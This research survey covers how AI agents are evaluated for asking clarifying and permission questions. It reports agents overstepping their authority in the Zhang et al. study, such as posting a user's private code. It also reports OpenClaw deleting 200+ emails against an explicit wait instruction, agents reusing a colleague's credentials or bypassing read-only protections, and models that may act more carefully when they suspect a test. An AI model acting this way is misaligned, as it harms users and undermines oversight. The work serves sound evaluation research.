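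A fact's regret depends on what other information the agent has. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle's early return deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that has every other hidden fact. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. An evaluator who measures each fact's regret separately can therefore mark a useful question as useless.

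Tang and colleagues use the term "twins" for similar facts that leave the plan unchanged. Twins serve as controls because an agent that asks about everything will learn them as often as the facts that matter. The models slightly preferred the facts that mattered, but this preference disappeared on most of the large tasks. The table covers all 43 tasks.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss with full information | Loss of first plan when asking | Loss of final plan |
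|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The final plan is a poor measure of asking, because the user can reject a plan up to twice and the agent learns from each rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The other three models' losses differed widely on the first plan but were nearly equal on the final one. Tang and colleagues therefore score asking by the first plan. The first attempt is also the one that matters in the branch case, because a user who objects after the deletion is too late to prevent it.

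Like the worst-case rule for choosing which side effects to ask about, regret doesn't depend on how likely a limit is to apply, so a limit that applies one day in a thousand counts as much as one that applies every other day. Tang and colleagues also ran each model only once per task, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Acting beyond the user's authority

An agent can have every fact it needs and still do something that nobody authorized. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and turned them into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed what would count as finishing it and which actions the request did not authorize. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent fixes the error, but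 also posts the user's private code on the forum from the user's account.

The evaluation covered four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three software frameworks, with both low and high reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. Higher reasoning effort made no overall difference to the rate. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorized action, so task success did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

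The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% versus 17.6% on matched tasks). They overstepped about as often when the action caused direct harm as when it didn't. A test that covers only attacks or damage would therefore miss much of the overstepping.

Every task derives from a case in which an agent had overstepped, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. It may also be too low for these tasks, since the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions on their list.

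Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Asking may have prevented some violations, but agents may also have asked more often in runs where they were already being more careful. An agent can ask about one thing and still overstep on another, and even if asking caused the whole difference, asking in every run would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

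An agent can break a direct instruction to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the agent OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails, and Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

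The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, in which an agent whose working memory is full replaces earlier material with a shorter version. The instruction to wait was apparently lost in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find.

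The account comes from Yue, and nobody seems to have confirmed the cause independently. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply doesn't rule out compaction, because the question reminded the agent of the instruction.

The agent's weeks of success on the small inbox were poor evidence of how it would handle the large one. An evaluator should test the agent with as much data as it will handle in practice, and check whether it still waits for approval after its context is compacted. Zhang and colleagues include tasks with enough material to obscure a limit set early on, but their runs last about five minutes, too short to show what happens over days of work. A developer can also put the approval requirement in the program that performs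 the deletions, where compaction can't remove it.

### What real sessions show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compares how often Claude Code asks for clarification with how often people interrupt it. The comparison covers about 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reproduced by MarketNews. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The Decoder reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones.

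These figures show that the agent asks more when the work is harder, as it should, but not whether it asks at the right moments, because nobody marked which turns needed a question. An agent that asked at random in 16.4% of turns would also have asked more than twice as often as people interrupted.

Interruptions are an imperfect sign of missed questions. In a breakdown published by the company Darwin, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context, which suggests that the agent could sometimes have asked for it. But 17% came because the agent seemed stuck or slow, and 7% because the person had enough help to continue alone. Users who aren't watching also won't interrupt, even if the agent behaves badly.

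The sessions don't contradict the findings of Zhang and colleagues either. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%), so at most 31% of its stops were mainly requests for permission. In the authority study, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs, more than any other model, but it still overstepped 16% to 25% of the time on the matched tasks.

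### Users who always know and always answer

Most of these benchmarks rely on simulated users who make asking look easier than it is. HiL-Bench's simulated user returns exactly the missing information when a question is about a blocker, and "irrelevant question" when it isn't. LHAW's answers only questions about the details that the researchers removed. If the agent asks for approval of anything else, the simulated user tells it to use its best judgement, so the test gives the agent no reason to ask for that approval.

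In the authority study, the simulated user has a list of forbidden actions and refuses any that the agent proposes. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so asking would probably prevent fewer violations with real people. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone treats the lower violation rate among agents that asked as a benefit of asking.

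To compare human and simulated users, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions, then ran the same agent on the same 22 tasks with an ordinary simulated user. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The simulated user left it out in 7% of its replies. People's replies were also about a third shorter than the simulated user's.

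With the simulated user, 48.5% of the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% with people. After revisions, the figures fell to 6.1% and 7.6%. The simulated user therefore made the agent look worse at asking but slightly better at recovering from a mistake. Because these errors run in opposite directions, an evaluator can't correct for them by assuming that simulated users always make the agent look better.

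Tang and colleagues then built a better simulated user, CalOp. Before each reply, a program uses rates from the human sessions to select whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, and how many facts to give. A language model then writes the reply. CalOp withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate.

However, the people in the study had the hidden facts in front of them, and a program checked each plan for them. Neither they nor CalOp could test how an agent handles a user who doesn't know the answer. An evaluator would have to add such users, along with some who reply hours later, change their minds or approve without reading.

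### Permission as a separate question

LHAW, HiL-Bench, QuestBench and Ask2Decide all concern missing facts, so an agent could do well on them and never ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests asking for facts and asking for permission separately. Each of its 156 scenarios describes a request and a proposed action, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 pairs, the two scenarios are meant to differ in one feature. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes moving a file to the Trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

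The pairs show a weakness in scoring models by how often they agree with people. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that asked whenever certain risky words appeared. It matched the majority view of three human annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them.

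The models also made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where the annotators would have stopped, and held back in 19% of the cases where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20% and 29%. The annotators were three computer science students who were unanimous on only about half the scenarios, so some of these mistakes are judgments on which reasonable people might disagree.

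The larger problem for evaluators is that models ask less when they do the work themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time when it was shown a proposed action. When it was given the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with tools and a way to ask, it ended with a question of any kind 4.2% of the time. All ten models asked less when acting. The cause is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways, including that the acting model has to think of the action itself. Even so, evaluators who want to know whether an agent will ask before deleting a branch need to test it on a task where it can delete one.

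An evaluator also needs a rule for when acting without asking counts as a fault. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes one. An action rests on certain claims about the request, such as "the user meant the branches on the server too". The action is licensed if each claim meets at least one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- What the agent has observed shows that the claim holds.
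- The agent asked, and the user confirmed the claim or authorized the action as it stood.
- The agent told the user about the claim while the user could still undo the action.

Under this rule, an agent may archive the branches and then report that it included those on the server, because the user can still restore them. If it permanently deletes them, it has overstepped, even if it reports the deletion. The rule doesn't penalize an agent for acting without asking when the action is reversible and the agent reports it honestly.

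### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may ask more often than it would in real use, which would make its asking policy look more careful than it is. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* tries to avoid this by starting from real coding sessions. The researchers cut each session partway through, and a second model then wrote the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands. They used 100 sessions, three situations and three models, for 900 runs.

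A judge compared these runs with other real sessions and chose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, about as often as the real sessions they came from (43%). It chose scenarios that a model wrote from scratch only 29% of the time. The tested model's output questioned whether the situation was real in five of the 900 runs, and never stated outright that it was in a test. One of the 100 untouched sessions contained a similar doubt.

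Each model had a different weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's password or key after its own had failed, although no model did this in more than about 6 of 100 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed the protection on a read-only file. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, Kimi K3 sometimes still did it, but the other two models stopped. Kimi K3 was also the most likely to treat a question such as "Why is this slow?" as an instruction to change something, at roughly twice the rate of the next model.

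The count of suspicious runs includes only those in which a model wrote down its suspicion, so the true number may be higher. An evaluator can look for effects of unwritten suspicion by comparing how often an agent asks in tests and in logged sessions of the same kind. If it asks much more often in the tests, the tests probably overstate how often it will ask a real user.
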